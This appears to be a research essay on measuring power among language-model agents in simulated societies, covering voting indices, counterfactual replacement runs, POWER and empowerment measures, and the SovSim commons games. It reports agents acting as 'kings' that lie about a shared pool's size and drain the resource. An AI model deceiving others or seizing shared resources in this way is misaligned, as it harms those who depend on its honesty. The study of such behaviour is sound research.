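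Control does not always require majority stakes. Suppose the investor and each firm in the chain own 20 per cent of the next firm, and 200 small shareholders who vote independently own the rest. By the earlier calculation, the largest shareholder has 97.7 per cent of the Banzhaf power at each level, while the investor's claim on C's value is 0.8 per cent. This control is less secure than control through a majority stake, because the small shareholders could organize and take it away.

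Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston studied chains of ownership among the world's transnational companies in 2011 and found that control was more concentrated than wealth. Abeltino and colleagues cite the study as evidence that shareholders can have influence far beyond their direct stakes. However, ownership data can only be used to work out who could win a vote, and a shareholder with enough votes to control a company may leave its decisions to the managers.

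Simulations that include firms can have the same problem. Assigning each firm's assets to its ultimate owners in proportion to their shares is a sensible way to measure wealth, but it would credit the investor in the first chain with only 13 per cent of C's assets, even though that investor decides what C does with all of its money.

### Does power eventually show up in holdings?

One could object that these gaps are temporary. An agent that can decide what others get will eventually use this to enrich itself, so its power should lead to unequal holdings if the simulation runs long enough. If an agent's supposed power never affects anyone's holdings, it may not matter much.

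*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) provides good evidence for the first part of this objection. Three agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet for 40 rounds on the state of a world made up of three random bits, which gave eight equally likely states. All three agents had sensors that read the same bit, but one sensor was always right, another was wrong 10 per cent of the time and the third 25 per cent. In each round, the agents divided their bets among the eight states, and those that had bet on the actual state split the pool in proportion to their bets.

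The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth in all five seeds. The paper's summary gives a figure of four out of five because it counts the seeds in which the full ranking by wealth matched the ranking by information. In the fifth, the two agents with faulty sensors tied at zero.

The theory Qian set out to test predicts such a result. If agents bet according to their beliefs, the difference between two agents' average growth in log wealth equals the difference in how much information they have. The perfect sensor provides 0.693 units of information per round (in natural logarithms), and the sensor with 10 per cent errors provides 0.368. The ratio of the better-informed agent's wealth to its closest rival's therefore typically grows by a factor of e^0.325, or 1.38, per round. If they started with equal balances, the better-informed agent would have about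 96 per cent of the pool after ten rounds.

Reckless betting may have sped this up. Qian reports that agents in a companion market tended to bet everything on what their signals implied. An agent that does this with a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time loses everything at the first wrong reading, and has only a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting 40 rounds. A more cautious agent with the same sensor would have become poor more slowly.

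The companion market also shows why researchers can't simply infer power from wealth. Two of its agents received identical information, so Qian predicted that they would end with nearly equal wealth. They did so in only two of the four seeds that produced a usable result. In the other two seeds, the agents made different bets in some round and the loser could not recover, so they ended with very unequal wealth.

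Qian's market was also unusually favourable to the objection. Every credit one agent won came from another, the agents could do nothing but bet, and no tax or transfer returned money to the losers, so an agent could use an advantage only to gain wealth. In other settings, at least three things can keep power from showing up in agents' holdings, however long the simulation runs.

An agent may leave its power unused, as a king does in one of Borah's simulations of a shared resource. Emerson defines power as a potential, which becomes visible only when one party demands something that another resists. The people in Cook and Emerson's experiment held back out of fairness or loyalty, and a language model may do so because of its training. But unused power can still affect others. If four agents know that the fifth will veto any proposal it dislikes, they may propose only what it will accept, and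 the record will contain no vetoes. Dahl's method could also miss this influence, because it requires the powerful party to act before the other responds.

Power can also serve purposes other than wealth. Dahl's professor used his to make a student read a book. An agent with a decisive vote might use it to choose which project a town builds or whom it admits, without gaining any credits. Emerson describes a process that keeps power from turning into wealth. A group that depends heavily on one member may give that member prestige, which is easy to provide, so that the member comes to depend on the group in return.

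Finally, redistribution can erase the effects of power before anyone measures them. Suppose five agents each earn 20 credits per round, and one of them collects all 100 and pays them out as it chooses. If it returns 20 to each agent, the balances at the end of the round are the same as if it had done nothing, and the Gini coefficient is 0. A record of transfers would show that it held 80 credits belonging to other agents and could have kept them. The tax planner in the AI Economist is a more extreme case, because it has no coins of its own and so does not appear on the list of holders.

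## Measuring power over other agents

Measuring power requires more information than a record of what each agent holds. Some measures need only the rules or the message log, while others need hundreds of extra runs. They also differ in what they measure: what an agent could do to the others, what it actually did to them, or what the others can still achieve for themselves.

### The range of outcomes an agent can impose

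The rules alone often show how much one agent can change another's outcome. For each ordered pair of agents i and j, the imposed-outcome range is

Rᵢⱼ = max xⱼ − min xⱼ,

where xⱼ is what j ends up with. The maximum and minimum cover everything i could do while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. Take the earlier example of five agents who earn 20 credits each, one of whom collects all 100 and pays them out as it chooses. The collector can leave any other agent with anything from 0 to 100 credits, so its range over each of them is 100. If the others cannot withhold their earnings, their own ranges are all 0. These values are the same whether the collector keeps everything or returns 20 credits to each agent.

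The range combines the power to help with the power to harm, so it is best to report both ends, along with what j gets if i does nothing. In the two-agent survival test, each agent began with 20 units of energy. If we assume that an agent can give away all its energy and that actions use none, each agent can raise the other to 40 units or kill it, a range of 40. Disabling one agent's attack cuts its range to 20, because it can then only help.

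The result also depends on how the researcher assumes j behaves. In the earlier colour game, one agent wins 10 credits if the two colours match and the other wins 10 if they differ. If j always picks red, i can make j win or lose 10 credits, a range of 20. If j tosses a coin and both choose at once, j's expected winnings are 0 whatever i does, so the range is 0. If i sees j's choice first, the range is 20 however j chooses. A researcher who used only j's recorded behaviour could therefore mistake j's carelessness for i's power.

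This method needs no runs, but it becomes impractical when agents have many possible actions over many rounds. It also misses persuasion, because the rules specify who may send a message but not how its reader will respond. It can also miss shared power. For example, one of five equal voters cannot change a decision when the other four agree, which is why voting-power indices average over all the ways the others could vote.

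### Replacing an agent and running the simulation again

Correlations in message and trade logs can be misleading evidence of influence. Suppose two sellers run on the same language model, both raise their prices after reading about a drought, and seller A always moves first. In the log, B follows A every time, although B would have done the same without A. Correlations can also miss real influence. If a collector returns 20 credits to every agent in every round, its behaviour never varies, so nothing in the log can correlate with it.

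Adding control variables can change an estimate and still leave its interpretation unclear. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), the regression coefficient linking an agent's social identity to its authority over decisions fell from 0.214 to a statistically insignificant 0.084 after controlling for the number of proposals the agent made.

A more reliable method is to change the agent and see what happens to the others. The researcher replaces agent i with some baseline b, reruns the simulation with matched seeds, and computes

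Δᵢⱼ = average over seeds of (xⱼ with i − xⱼ with b in place of i).

When an agent's action is changed, the software has to generate the rest of the game again rather than just edit the log, because later decisions depend on the history (*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, 2026). The baseline can replace the agent's decisions throughout the run or only one of them. *MACIE* (2025) uses the first approach, drawing several baseline action sequences for each agent and averaging the results. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method for the second, called C3, which keeps the history up to the chosen decision, samples other messages or actions the agent could have chosen, and compares what follows.

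An average can hide influence, because an agent that doubles j's wealth in half the runs and wipes it out in the other half may have an average effect near zero. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this, but chance alone makes those differences positive. If j's outcome varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 credits, and matching the seeds removes none of that variation, two sets of runs with the same agents will differ by an average of about 11 credits per pair. Researchers can account for this with a placebo, rerunning the simulation without replacing anyone. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to single statements. It removes every mention of a claim that seemed to support a later one, and compares the result with sham edits that rewrite the context but keep the claim. The removals confirmed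 149 of 160 suspected links.

An agent's measured importance can depend greatly on whether it is removed or replaced. Removing the only baker also removes the bread, so the others may starve even if the baker never made an important decision. Replacing the baker keeps the bakery open, so the difference reflects the baker's choices. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on teams of GPT-5.4 agents. In one set of tests, five workers and an orchestrator that assigned their tasks solved crafting problems from Minecraft. The researchers measured how evenly importance was spread using normalised entropy, which is 1 when all agents matter equally and 0 when only one matters. It was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they swapped an agent's model for a weaker one. With six agents, these values correspond to about 2.8 and 5.3 equally important agents.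 The team depended heavily on having an orchestrator, but not especially on which model filled that role.

Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut, in which a language model reads about the team and predicts what would happen without a given agent. Its predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of the crafting problems, mostly because it predicted success where the team failed without that agent. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

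Replacing one agent at a time can miss the power of agents that duplicate each other. Suppose either of two gatekeepers can open a door. Each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing one changes nothing and both score 0, although removing both would lock everyone out. If the door needs both gatekeepers, each is necessary but not sufficient, so removing either one locks the door and both get the full score. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) recommends separating necessary from sufficient causes in simulated communities.

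The Shapley value averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could join, as the Shapley–Shubik index does for votes. It gives each gatekeeper half the credit in both cases. It requires a run for every combination of agents, which means 32 combinations for five agents and over a million for 20. One-at-a-time replacement needs only n + 1 sets of runs for n agents, though 100 agents and nine seeds still require 909 runs. Lu and colleagues found that the two methods usually ranked agents similarly but agreed much less on office tasks where two agents had the same role.

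Their outcome was the team's success rate, but to measure power over others, a researcher would record each remaining agent's own outcome. A single replacement also shows only one possible result. If several replacements have different aims, such as maximising j's wealth and minimising it, the spread in j's outcomes, beyond what chance would produce, is a lower bound on the imposed-outcome range. These runs can include the effects of persuasion, which a researcher cannot work out from the rules alone.

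### Positions in a network

If extra runs are too expensive, a researcher can draw a network of who messages or trades with whom. Abeltino and colleagues review the standard measures of centrality, meaning how important a position in a network is:

- Degree counts an agent's links, or adds up their weights.
- Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for links to agents that are themselves central.
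- Betweenness counts how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others.
- Closeness is 1 divided by the total distance to all other agents.

Centralisation describes the whole network. For degree, it is

C = Σ(d_max − dᵢ) ÷ ((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where dᵢ is agent i's number of links and d_max is the highest number any agent has. It is 1 when every message passes through one hub and 0 when all agents have the same number of links.

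Betweenness assumes that messages or goods take the shortest route. Flow betweenness drops this assumption and measures how much of the maximum flow between two agents passes through a third. The link with the lowest capacity limits the flow along each route. Flow betweenness suits trades better than messages because a trade link has a natural capacity.

An agent can have high centrality but little power. Suppose five traders stand in a line, A–B–C–D–E, and each can make one trade per round with a neighbour. C has the highest betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality, and ties with B and D for degree. But at most two trades can take place, and any two trades include both B and D and leave out A, C or E. B and D can therefore demand good terms from C by threatening to trade with A and E, which have no other partners. This is Emerson's point about alternatives, which centrality doesn't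 capture because it is calculated from links without regard to what each partner could do instead.

An agent can be central in a message network without having power over others, since they may not act on its messages. The Moltbook account with 2,480 comments would have a high degree even if its comments never changed another account's behaviour. Centrality is therefore most useful for deciding which agents to replace first.

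### Ranking agents by their contests

When two agents want incompatible things, one of them often gives way. With enough such contests, a researcher can rank the agents by dominance. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model on the Elo scale familiar from chess, in which the probability that i beats j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/400)).

Agents can be rated on a scale where one rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64 per cent of their contests. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) fits such ratings to board games with more than two players by treating each final ranking as a set of pairwise wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Contests over resources among several agents could be scored the same way.

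Researchers can fit ratings to all contests at once or update them after each one. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) updates them, adding 32 × (actual result − expected result) to an agent's rating after each contest. If the lower-rated agent in the example wins, it gains about 20 points. Updating makes the final ratings depend partly on the order of the contests, which fitting all contests at once avoids.

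A single scale cannot represent the cycles of dominance that Emerson described, but a simple count shows whether they are common. If every pair of agents has a clear winner and wᵢ is the number of opponents that agent i beats, the number of cyclic triples is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

If five agents have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, their results contain no cycles. If all five have two wins, half of the ten triples are cycles, which is twice the average for random results. A ranking would then be misleading.

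Contests also need a clear loser if they are to measure one agent's power over another. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that the less capable of two models deferred to the other in 78 per cent of trials. This is a sign of dominance only if the more capable model deferred much less often in the same trials. When the researchers gave the less capable model higher status, both models deferred about 75 per cent of the time, so a high rate of deference can be mutual. Even a clear winner may have little power outside the contest.

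### What an agent can still achieve

One agent's power over another can also be measured by how much the first agent can change what the second is able to do.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define POWER as the average reward an agent could obtain from its present state if it acted optimally, over many possible reward functions. Formally,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

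where R(s) is the reward in the present state, V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from there, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each round relative to the one before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the agent can no longer affect. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with one possible future has a POWER of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two lasting outcomes has 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k such outcomes it is k/(k + 1).

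Empowerment comes from information theory. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states:

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where I is the mutual information, or how many bits the action A reveals about the later state S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals instead. If V(g) is the probability of attaining goal g when one tries to, their measure is

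W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals. They set ζ to 2, which favours reliable goals over uncertain ones.

A small example shows how the three measures differ. Agent B stands in a corridor with four rooms, each of which satisfies one goal, and a gatekeeper decides where B can go. B carries out its choices without mistakes.

| What the gatekeeper does | POWER | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
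|---|---|---|---|
| Lets B enter any room | 0.80 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Obeys B half the time, otherwise picks a room at random | 0.65 | 0.45 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Blocks three rooms | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always picks a room at random | 0.50 | 0 bits | −2 bits |

With all four goals attainable, B has 2 bits of goal-attainment power. With three rooms blocked, B can attain only one goal, but with certainty, so its power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. When the room is picked at random, B attains each goal with probability 1/4, so the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 and B's power is log₂ (1/4) = −2 bits. Only this measure separates the last two rows, because one certain goal scores higher than a 1/4 chance at each of four. The gatekeeper's power over B is the difference between the best and worst rows, which is 0.30 for POWER, 2 bits for empowerment and 4 bits for goal-attainment power.

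The successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives almost the same formula from axioms. One axiom requires that adding an unreachable goal leaves the score unchanged, and another that the power in two independent situations adds up. The paper also requires the list to include at least one goal that the present state already satisfies, so the score can never be negative. If delays don't matter, adding "be in the corridor" to B's list raises the score in the first row from 2 to 2.32 bits and the score in the last from −2 to 0.32 bits. The scores therefore depend on how the researcher lists the goals, and splitting one goal into two similar ones can raise them.

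POWER depends in the same way on the chosen rewards. If the only reward function rewards B just for being in the first room, blocking the other three doesn't reduce B's POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable choice of rewards can give even a dead end the highest POWER.

Empowerment can be measured without specifying goals or rewards, but it doesn't reflect how much the outcomes matter. An agent that can set another's balance to 19, 20, 21 or 22 credits has 2 bits of influence over it, while one that can set it to 0 or 20 has 1 bit. The second agent ranks higher by imposed-outcome range, with 20 credits to the first agent's 3.

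*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version of empowerment from text logs. The method trains a neural network to estimate how much information about the agent's action improves predictions of later observations. In small puzzles where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had a rank correlation with them of between 0.80 and 0.94, using 800 logged runs. The estimates also rose when an agent gained access. On a shopping site's administration pages, entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones (the negative value comes from the approximation).

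The estimates can also rise when an agent's actions don't help it. On one set of tasks, a Qwen model went to outside websites in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment. Song and colleagues use the actions an agent actually takes, so an agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores 0. The collector that always returns 20 credits would therefore appear to have no power. The researchers also say that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. Replacing the later state with j's balance could focus the measure on another agent, but it would still miss unused power.

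What an agent can achieve depends on what the other agents do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Stavrianos therefore defines a player's POWER as the average of the best reward the player could get while the other players' strategies stay fixed. In the colour game, if both agents always pick red, the one that wants a match gets 10 credits and the other could get 10 by switching to blue. Their POWER adds up to 20, although one agent's gain is always the other's loss. If both choose at random, neither can expect to gain by changing, and the total is 0. Stavrianos proves that in any game with a fixed total reward, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when every player is responding optimally to the others.

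### Power through advice

An agent that can only talk has an imposed-outcome range of 0 if its listener ignores it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures an adviser's power as the largest deviation it can cause from what a person would do by default:

Dev = max TV(behaviour with advice, default behaviour).

The maximum is over everything the adviser could say. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two patterns of behaviour give to the same event. For a single yes-or-no choice, this distance is the change in probability that Dahl used. Oberman applies it to a whole course of behaviour, with less weight on later rounds.

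Suppose a person would always choose A without advice, an adviser always recommends B, and the person follows the advice with probability ε = 0.3. The adviser's power over one choice is then 0.3. Oberman measures the person's own power as the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the person can guarantee 0.7 per round, which is 0.3 less than without the adviser. This loss equals the adviser's power here, but the two amounts can differ because an adviser can change what someone does without making them worse off.

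Reliance can also grow during the interaction. In Oberman's model,

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and no fading, ε rises from 0 to 0.65 in ten rounds, so a measurement at the start would find no power at all. An adviser rewarded for approval may have a reason to build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough to repay the effort. In Oberman's worked example, this happens in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead.

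To apply the measure to a language-model agent, a researcher can run the listener repeatedly without the adviser and then with advisers instructed to steer it in different directions. Using too few runs will exaggerate the deviation. If the listener chooses between two options at random and the adviser has no effect, the share of runs in which it picks a given option will still differ by 0.18 on average between ten runs with advice and ten without. The test also measures only the influence of the advisers used, so a more persuasive adviser could have more power.

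### Using measures of human power for agents

Heitzig and Potham designed both of their measures for people living with an AI system, and Oberman's is for a person who takes an AI's advice. POWER comes from a theory of agents that act optimally, and empowerment applies to anything that acts and has effects. None of these measures was designed to compare the members of a society of language-model agents.

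Using POWER for such a society assumes that the agents would make the best use of their options. POWER therefore describes an agent's position, so a weak model in a strong position would get a high score. In a note added to Stavrianos's post, Turner warns against treating the reward functions used in training as an AI's goals. The reward functions in POWER are better understood as a list of things an agent might be asked to do.

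Goal-attainment power takes mistakes into account, but it needs a model of how an agent would behave with each possible goal. With a language-model agent, a researcher can put each goal in the prompt and count successes. This assumes that the agent pursues a prompted goal much as it would pursue the same goal if it had it otherwise. Small samples again inflate the result, because the square of an estimated probability is, on average, larger than the square of the true probability. With four goals, each attainable half the time, the true sum of squares is 1 and the power is 0 bits. Five trials per goal give an average sum of 1.2, which corresponds to roughly 0.26 bits.

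Oberman's measure depends on the listener having a stable default. A person's habits may provide one, but a sentence in a language-model agent's prompt can change its default. Reliance can build up only if the agent's memory or notes carry over between rounds.

Some features of these measures also rest on moral arguments about people. Oberman uses the worst case because, on one view of freedom, people are unfree if they are at the mercy of someone else, even if that person treats them well. A researcher can still calculate the worst case for agents, but a low value does not by itself mean anyone has been wronged.

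### When an index of power scores makes sense

A researcher who has given each agent a power score may want to summarise the scores with a Gini coefficient or a Herfindahl index. The Gini coefficient needs scores that are never negative and have a meaningful zero. The Herfindahl index also needs a common total, because it squares each agent's share of that total.

| Score | Common total | Suitable index |
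|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf shares | 1, by construction | Both |
| Shapley values from replacement runs | The effect of replacing every agent | Both, if no value is negative |
| Number of links | Twice the number of links in the network | Both, for the concentration of links |
| Effects of replacing one agent at a time | None | Gini, if no effect is negative |
| Imposed-outcome ranges | None | Gini |
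| Elo ratings | None, and the zero is arbitrary | Neither |
| Goal-attainment power in bits | None | Gini for the 2026 version, with care |

The two gatekeepers' one-at-a-time effects have no common total, since they add up to 0 when either can open the door and to twice the full effect when both must agree. Their Shapley values add up to the full effect in both cases. Imposed-outcome ranges can also overlap, so the collector's ranges over the other four agents add up to 400 credits although there are only 100 to distribute. A Gini coefficient of such sums can describe how uneven the scores are, but the scores are not shares of a real total.

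Elo ratings fail more seriously because, as *The Token Games* (2026) explains, only the differences between them have meaning, so the paper sets one model's rating to an arbitrary 1,000. Three agents rated 1,600, 1,500 and 1,400 have a Gini coefficient of 0.03. Subtracting 1,400 from each rating leaves every predicted result unchanged but raises the coefficient to 0.44. Converting each rating E to a strength, 10^(E/400), solves this problem, because adding a constant to every rating multiplies every strength by the same factor. The coefficient is then 0.24 for both sets of ratings.

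Bits have a meaningful zero, but they are logarithms. Agents with 2, 1 and 0 bits have a Gini coefficient of 0.44, whereas the equivalent numbers of goals they can reach with certainty, 4, 2 and 1, have a coefficient of 0.29. Researchers therefore have to say whether they are comparing bits or goals. Bits also have no fixed total, since giving one agent more options need not take any from another. POWER has no fixed total in general either. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021) contrasts games with a fixed total reward, where POWER is scarce, with games in which all players receive the same reward and one player's POWER need not come at another's expense.

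Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper combines individual scores without treating them as shares:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is one person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, while 4 bits for one and none for the other give −0.09. The formula protects the least powerful, but like other composite scores it mixes the amount of power with its distribution.

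Shares have the opposite weakness, because they don't show how much power the agents have. If two agents can each take 1 credit from the other, each has half of the total imposed-outcome range, and the Herfindahl index is 0.5. The index is still 0.5 if each can take everything the other has.

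## Equal payoffs under an agent that can take everything

Borah's simulation, SovSim, lets one agent take everything the others leave in a shared pool and scores how equally the payoffs are divided. The score is often close to 1, including in runs where that agent destroyed the pool.

### Four games with one pool

In each game, four agents running on the same language model share a pool of $120. Each round they choose how much to take, in multiples of $3. The rest doubles, up to a cap of $120, so the pool refills completely if at least $60 remains. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the run ends. Otherwise it lasts 12 rounds. An agent's payoff for a round is

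payoff = (amount the agent takes) ÷ 3 + (amount left in the pool) ÷ 4.

All four agents receive the second term. A dollar left in the pool is therefore worth 25 cents to each of them, while a dollar taken is worth 33 cents to the taker and nothing to the others. An agent that takes a dollar gains about 8 cents in the current round and costs the other three a total of 75 cents.

The games differ in what one agent can do:

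- **Symmetric game:** Four citizens choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- **Boss game:** Three workers choose first. The boss sees their choices and then takes up to $30.
- **King game:** Three peasants take up to $30 each. The king sees their choices and can then take everything that remains.
- **Misreporting game:** The king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie. The peasants see only the announcement.

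Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. The symmetric game lasted all 12 rounds in 52 of its 55 runs, the boss game in 36, the king game in 15 and the misreporting game in 7. These counts include runs in which the agents emptied the pool in round 12.

### What a king can do to a peasant

Suppose the three peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes nothing, each peasant's payoff is 5 + 75/4 = 23.75. If the king takes everything, it is 5. The king's imposed-outcome range over each peasant is therefore 18.75, although its own payoff rises only from 18.75 to 25 when it takes everything.

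A peasant has much less power over another peasant. Taking $30 instead of nothing lowers the other's payoff by 30/4 = 7.5, if nobody else changes what they take. Later reactions could make the effect larger or smaller.

A boss also has a range of 7.5, because it can take no more than a worker. Its advantage is seeing the workers' choices before making its own. Even if the boss takes $30 every round, the workers can keep the pool full by taking $9 each, which brings the total to $57. Peasants have no such defence against a king that takes everything. If they take $15 each for as long as the pool lasts, the king can leave each of them with either 285 or 5 over the whole game.

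Peasants can reduce the king's power only by leaving less for it to take. If each takes $30, the king's range falls to 7.5 and each peasant is sure of at least 10. But this damages the resource, because the pool is left with at most $30 and can refill to no more than $60.

### Human bosses and kings

The games come from an experiment in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), which put 280 students into 70 groups of four. Some groups played with the same $120 pool and payoff formula, but for only one round. In a parallel set of games, each person started with $10 of private money and could contribute some of it to a group fund, which tripled in value. The two sets allowed the same combinations of payoffs.

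With a common pool, groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals, but groups with a king earned significantly less. On average, each peasant took about $17, which left about $70, and the king took about $48 of that. The paper reports the king's withdrawal as $18.16 because its chart shows each withdrawal relative to $30. At these averages, the king earned about $22 and each peasant about $11, which gives a payoff equality of 0.86.

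Kings took an average of only $0.63 from the group fund when the peasants had contributed private money to it, although peasants contributed about as much in this game as they left in the common pool in the other. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity. A contribution improves the king's options, so the king may respond generously, whereas every withdrawal from a common pool makes those options worse.

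In a later experiment, *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024), people played the games over several rounds. The powerful player earned more than the others in the common-pool version but not in the contribution version. So among people too, one player can have far more power than the rest without earning more.

### Similar scores, different kings

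The table compares some of SovSim's results. With four agents, payoff equality can range from 0.25 to 1. The number of rounds includes the one in which the pool collapsed.

| Model | Game | Payoff equality | Average rounds | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Symmetric | 0.996 | 12.0 | 1,052 |
| GPT-4o | King | 0.960 | 12.0 | 953 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | King | 0.960 | 12.0 | 916 |
| o3 | Misreporting | 0.953 | 8.6 | 587 |
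| GPT-5 | King | 0.952 | 3.8 | 185 |
| Grok-4.1 | King | 0.962 | 2.0 | 118 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Misreporting | 0.551 | 1.2 | 46 |
| Grok-4.1 | Misreporting | 0.250 | 1.0 | 40 |

GPT-4o's peasants usually took about $12 each, leaving $84, but the king took only about $15 to $20 a round until the last round. Self-interest alone could explain this restraint, since the king could take up to $24 without stopping the pool from refilling. Taking all $84 in the first round would have ended the game and earned the king 28, whereas it earned about 275 by waiting.

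Gemini's king has the same score but was the poorest agent in its society. The published figures fit a run in which the king took nothing in two rounds, $6 in nine rounds and $30 in the last round, while each peasant took $21 in one round, $18 in ten rounds and $30 in the last. In that run, the king ends with about 192 and each peasant with 241. Payoff equality does not show whether the most powerful agent is the richest or the poorest.

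o3's king lied about the pool in 39 of 43 rounds, or 90.7 per cent, and was off by an average of $44. In the first round of one run, it announced $80 when the pool held $120, and then took nothing. A peasant who believed this would think that the group could safely take only $40 instead of $60. The lie could therefore influence the peasants even though the king left the money alone, and nothing in the payoffs would show it.

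It is unclear how much the lies changed what o3's peasants did. Their prompt included the commons' true starting value, $120, and a warning that the announcement might be false, and one peasant mentioned the true value in its reasoning. The peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 57 per cent of their choices, compared with 68 per cent in the ordinary king game. The difference is consistent with a modest effect, but the pools also had different histories. A better test would rerun the misreporting game with the same seeds and a king forced to tell the truth.

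Across the six models that Borah analysed in most detail, payoff equality was 0.10 lower in the misreporting game than in the king game. The king took a larger share of what the peasants left, but the pool did not collapse detectably sooner. Borah concludes that misreporting mainly redistributes payoffs towards the king. Another possibility is that being invited to lie makes the king greedier. Annotators who read samples of the GPT-4o king's reasoning judged 90 per cent of it to be concerned with others' welfare in the king game, but only 50 per cent in the misreporting game.

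GPT-5 scored 0.952 because its agents all received similarly low payoffs. All five runs of its king game collapsed, and the total payoff was less than a fifth of GPT-4o's. GPT-5's peasants took more than their sustainable share in 64 per cent of their choices, compared with 8 per cent for its citizens. Some peasants reasoned that taking the maximum was safest because the king might empty the pool anyway.

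With a boss instead of a king, GPT-5's agents earned 942 in total and the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Payoff equality was slightly lower, at 0.938, so ranking the two societies by equality alone would favor the one with the king, which collapsed.

The king's power can also change the peasants' behaviour before the king acts, so the pool can collapse even if the king intends to hold back. In the first round of o3's king game, the peasants took an average of about $20 each, though the pool would have stayed full only if all four agents had averaged $15 or less. One o3 peasant argued that it should take the full $30 because the king would almost certainly take whatever the peasants left.

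Grok-4.1's king game has the highest score of any king or misreporting game in the table, and its king destroyed the pool in the second round. If the peasants took equal amounts, only one sequence fits the published figures. In the first round, the peasants took $21 each and the king took nothing. In the second, the peasants took $18 each and the king took $57 of the remaining $60. The payoffs were 28 for each peasant and 34 for the king. The king earned less than the peasants in the first round because it took nothing, and this offset most of its gain in the second.

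### When equality does fall

GPT-4o-mini's misreporting game has a payoff equality of 0.551. In the first round of one game, the king announced a pool of $150, more than the pool can hold. The peasants took $9 each, and the king took $81 of the remaining $93. The king's payoff was 30, and each peasant's was 6. Grok-4.1's misreporting game had the lowest possible payoff equality, 0.250, because the peasants took nothing and the king took all $120.

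These scores also depend on how much the peasants take before the king moves. In the king game with Gemma-3-27B, equality was 0.475 and the total payoff was 40, which is consistent with the peasants taking $9 each and the king taking the other $93. If the peasants had taken $30 each and the king the remaining $30, all four would have had a payoff of 10. The total would still be 40 and the king would still have emptied the pool, but payoff equality would be 1.

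The o4-mini agents came close to this. Their peasants took about $27 each in the first round of the king game, and the pool lasted an average of 1.2 rounds. Payoff equality was 0.930, but the total payoff was only 54.

In the king game, a low score is therefore much more informative than a high one. All four models that scored below 0.9 had kings that took at least 80 per cent of what the peasants left in the first round, and their pools collapsed within two rounds. The other seven models scored between 0.930 and 0.975, but the average lifetime of their pools ranged from 1.2 to 12 rounds.

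### Why the payoff formula favours equality

The equal share of the remaining pool raises these scores considerably. When four citizens take $15 each, that share provides 15 of each agent's 20 units of payoff. If a king takes $60 and the peasants take nothing, the pool still refills completely, and the king receives 35 units while each peasant receives 15. Payoff equality is then 0.81, the lowest value possible in any round that leaves enough for a full refill. GPT-4o's 0.960 therefore looks less impressive than it would if the lowest possible value were 0.25.

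GPT-5's boss game shows the same effect over a whole run. Its results fit a boss that took $30 every round and workers that each took $9 a round until the last, when they also took $30. In that case, the boss took $360 in total and each worker took $129. An equality score based on these amounts would be 0.77, but the score based on payoffs is 0.94. Reporting both scores would show how much of the equality comes from the formula rather than the agents' choices.

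### The last round

Round 12 is the last, so there is no future pool to protect. GPT-4o's king increased its take from about $15 to about $75 and wrote that regeneration no longer mattered. If the peasants took $12 each, they each received 6.25 and the king received 27.25, so the round's payoff equality was 0.66. The score for the whole run is 0.960 because the eleven earlier rounds were much more equal and had higher payoffs.

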